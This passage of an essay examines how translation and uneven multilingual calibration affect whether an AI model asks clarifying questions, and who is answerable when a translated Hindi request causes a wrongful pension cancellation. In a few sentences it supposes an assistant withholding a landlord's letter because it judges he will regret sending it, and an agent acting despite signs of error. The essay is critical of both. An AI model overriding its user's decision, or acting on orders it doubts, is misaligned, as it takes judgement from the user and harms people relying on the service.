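The last case is a model whose training taught it to ask in English but not in, say, Marathi. No study seems to have measured this directly, and the contact deletion isn't a clean example, because translation also changed the text. There is better evidence about confidence, which a model needs in order to know when to ask. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models were more confident in the right one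 82% of the time in English and 60% in the African languages (chance would be 50%). To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could have answered only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

The questions may simply have been harder for the models in those languages. When Grimbly used a harder subset of the English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. Training can also make confidence less reliable. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction training in well-resourced languages could make models much more confident in low-resource ones with little or no gain in accuracy.

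If the model doesn't notice the ambiguity in Marathi, this is a competence failure under Christiano's definition. If it notices but asks only English speakers what they meant, this may be an alignment failure. His definition relates an AI to a particular operator, so a model could be aligned with one user and not with another. A developer could check whether the model notices the ambiguity by showing it the Marathi request and asking whether the request is ambiguous.

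| | Is the model aligned, on Christiano's definition? | Is the service aligned with this user? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't tell that the request is mistranslated | Yes | No | A better translator, the original text or a confirmation |
| The model sees signs of an error and acts anyway | Only if it misjudged whether to ask | No | Training the model to act on its doubts |
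| The model asks in English but not in Marathi | Yes, if it misses the ambiguity in Marathi; doubtful if it notices | No | Training and testing in Marathi |

The whole-service view gives the same answer every time. That answer is right for the farmer, but an engineer can't use it to work out what to change. Christiano's definition is more useful for that, as long as nobody takes "the model is aligned" to mean that the service is ready for farmers.

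Translating the Marathi request into English might fix the last case, because the model does ask when the request is in English. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that translating inputs narrows the differences between languages when a system uses one confidence cut-off for all of them. But translation also puts the user back in the first case, where the model can't detect the translator's mistakes.

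### The case for obeying the words

Gabriel reports broad agreement among technical researchers that an AI shouldn't follow instructions in an extremely literal way, and the large developers say the same in their published rules. In a footnote, though, he mentions a vision in which the AI works more like a tool, under a person's continuous direction. He doesn't use this to defend literal compliance, but there is a good defence of it.

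A literal assistant is predictable. Its user can learn what each wording does and change the wording if the result is wrong. It is also easy to audit, because an inspector can compare the order with the action without having to reconstruct how the model interpreted the order. Most importantly, it leaves the judgement with the user. If a landlord tells his assistant to send an angry letter at nine, an assistant that reads for intent may decide that he will regret it and hold the letter back. Sometimes it will be right, but the decision should still be his. And when millions of people use the same model, a mistaken theory about what people really want affects all of them.

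An assistant can't avoid some interpretation, since "call Ravi" doesn't specify which number to use. The defence still holds if the assistant interprets as little as it can, but it is much weaker when a translator has written the words.

The farmer can't learn how his wording affects what the assistant does if the same Hindi sentence is translated differently next month. An inspector who compares the English order with the action will see that they match, and will approve the cancellation. When the translator had to choose between "contact" and "contacts", a literal assistant obeys that choice as if the farmer had made it, so it is no longer deferring to the farmer's judgement.

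Part of the defence can be recovered. An auditor can start from the original Hindi, and the service can ask the farmer to confirm the cancellation in fixed Hindi wording. If he presses "yes", he has adopted those words, and the assistant should do exactly what they say. Literal compliance is still a poor rule for the translated request that led to the confirmation.

### When translator and model have different suppliers

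Jugalbandi's translator came from AI4Bharat and its language model from OpenAI. If a service built like that cancelled a pension by mistake, the translator's supplier could say that it never promised perfect translations, the model's supplier could say that its model followed the English instructions it received, and both could be right.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that work on the safety of large models mostly concerns "upstream" matters, which don't depend on a particular application, while traditional safety engineering works "downstream", on a system in its context of use. The two suppliers may not know that their products will handle pension cancellations in Hindi, but the organisation that put the service together does. It chose both components, gave the assistant the power to cancel applications, and decided whether to ask for confirmation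 and what records to keep. It should be the first to answer to the farmer, much as passengers would look to Boeing rather than the maker of the sensor.

The suppliers should still be responsible for what only they control. A translation company can measure how often its system omits a negative in each language and warn its customers before an update changes that rate. A model company can test whether its model responds to contradictory requests with clarifying questions in every language the company advertises support for.

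Dividing the blame after a failure requires the original request, its English translation and a log of what the assistant did. Even if a correct translation would have prevented the failure, the model may still share the blame. In the contact deletion, a question from the agent might also have prevented the failure, so each supplier could truthfully say that the other could have stopped it. A contract between suppliers would need a rule for such cases. Caciolai and colleagues needed one too when they sorted the agent's failures.

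Legal liability will depend on the country and the contracts. The farmer has seen neither the English nor the contracts, so he can't work out which company to complain to. The service therefore needs to take his complaint and pursue the suppliers itself.
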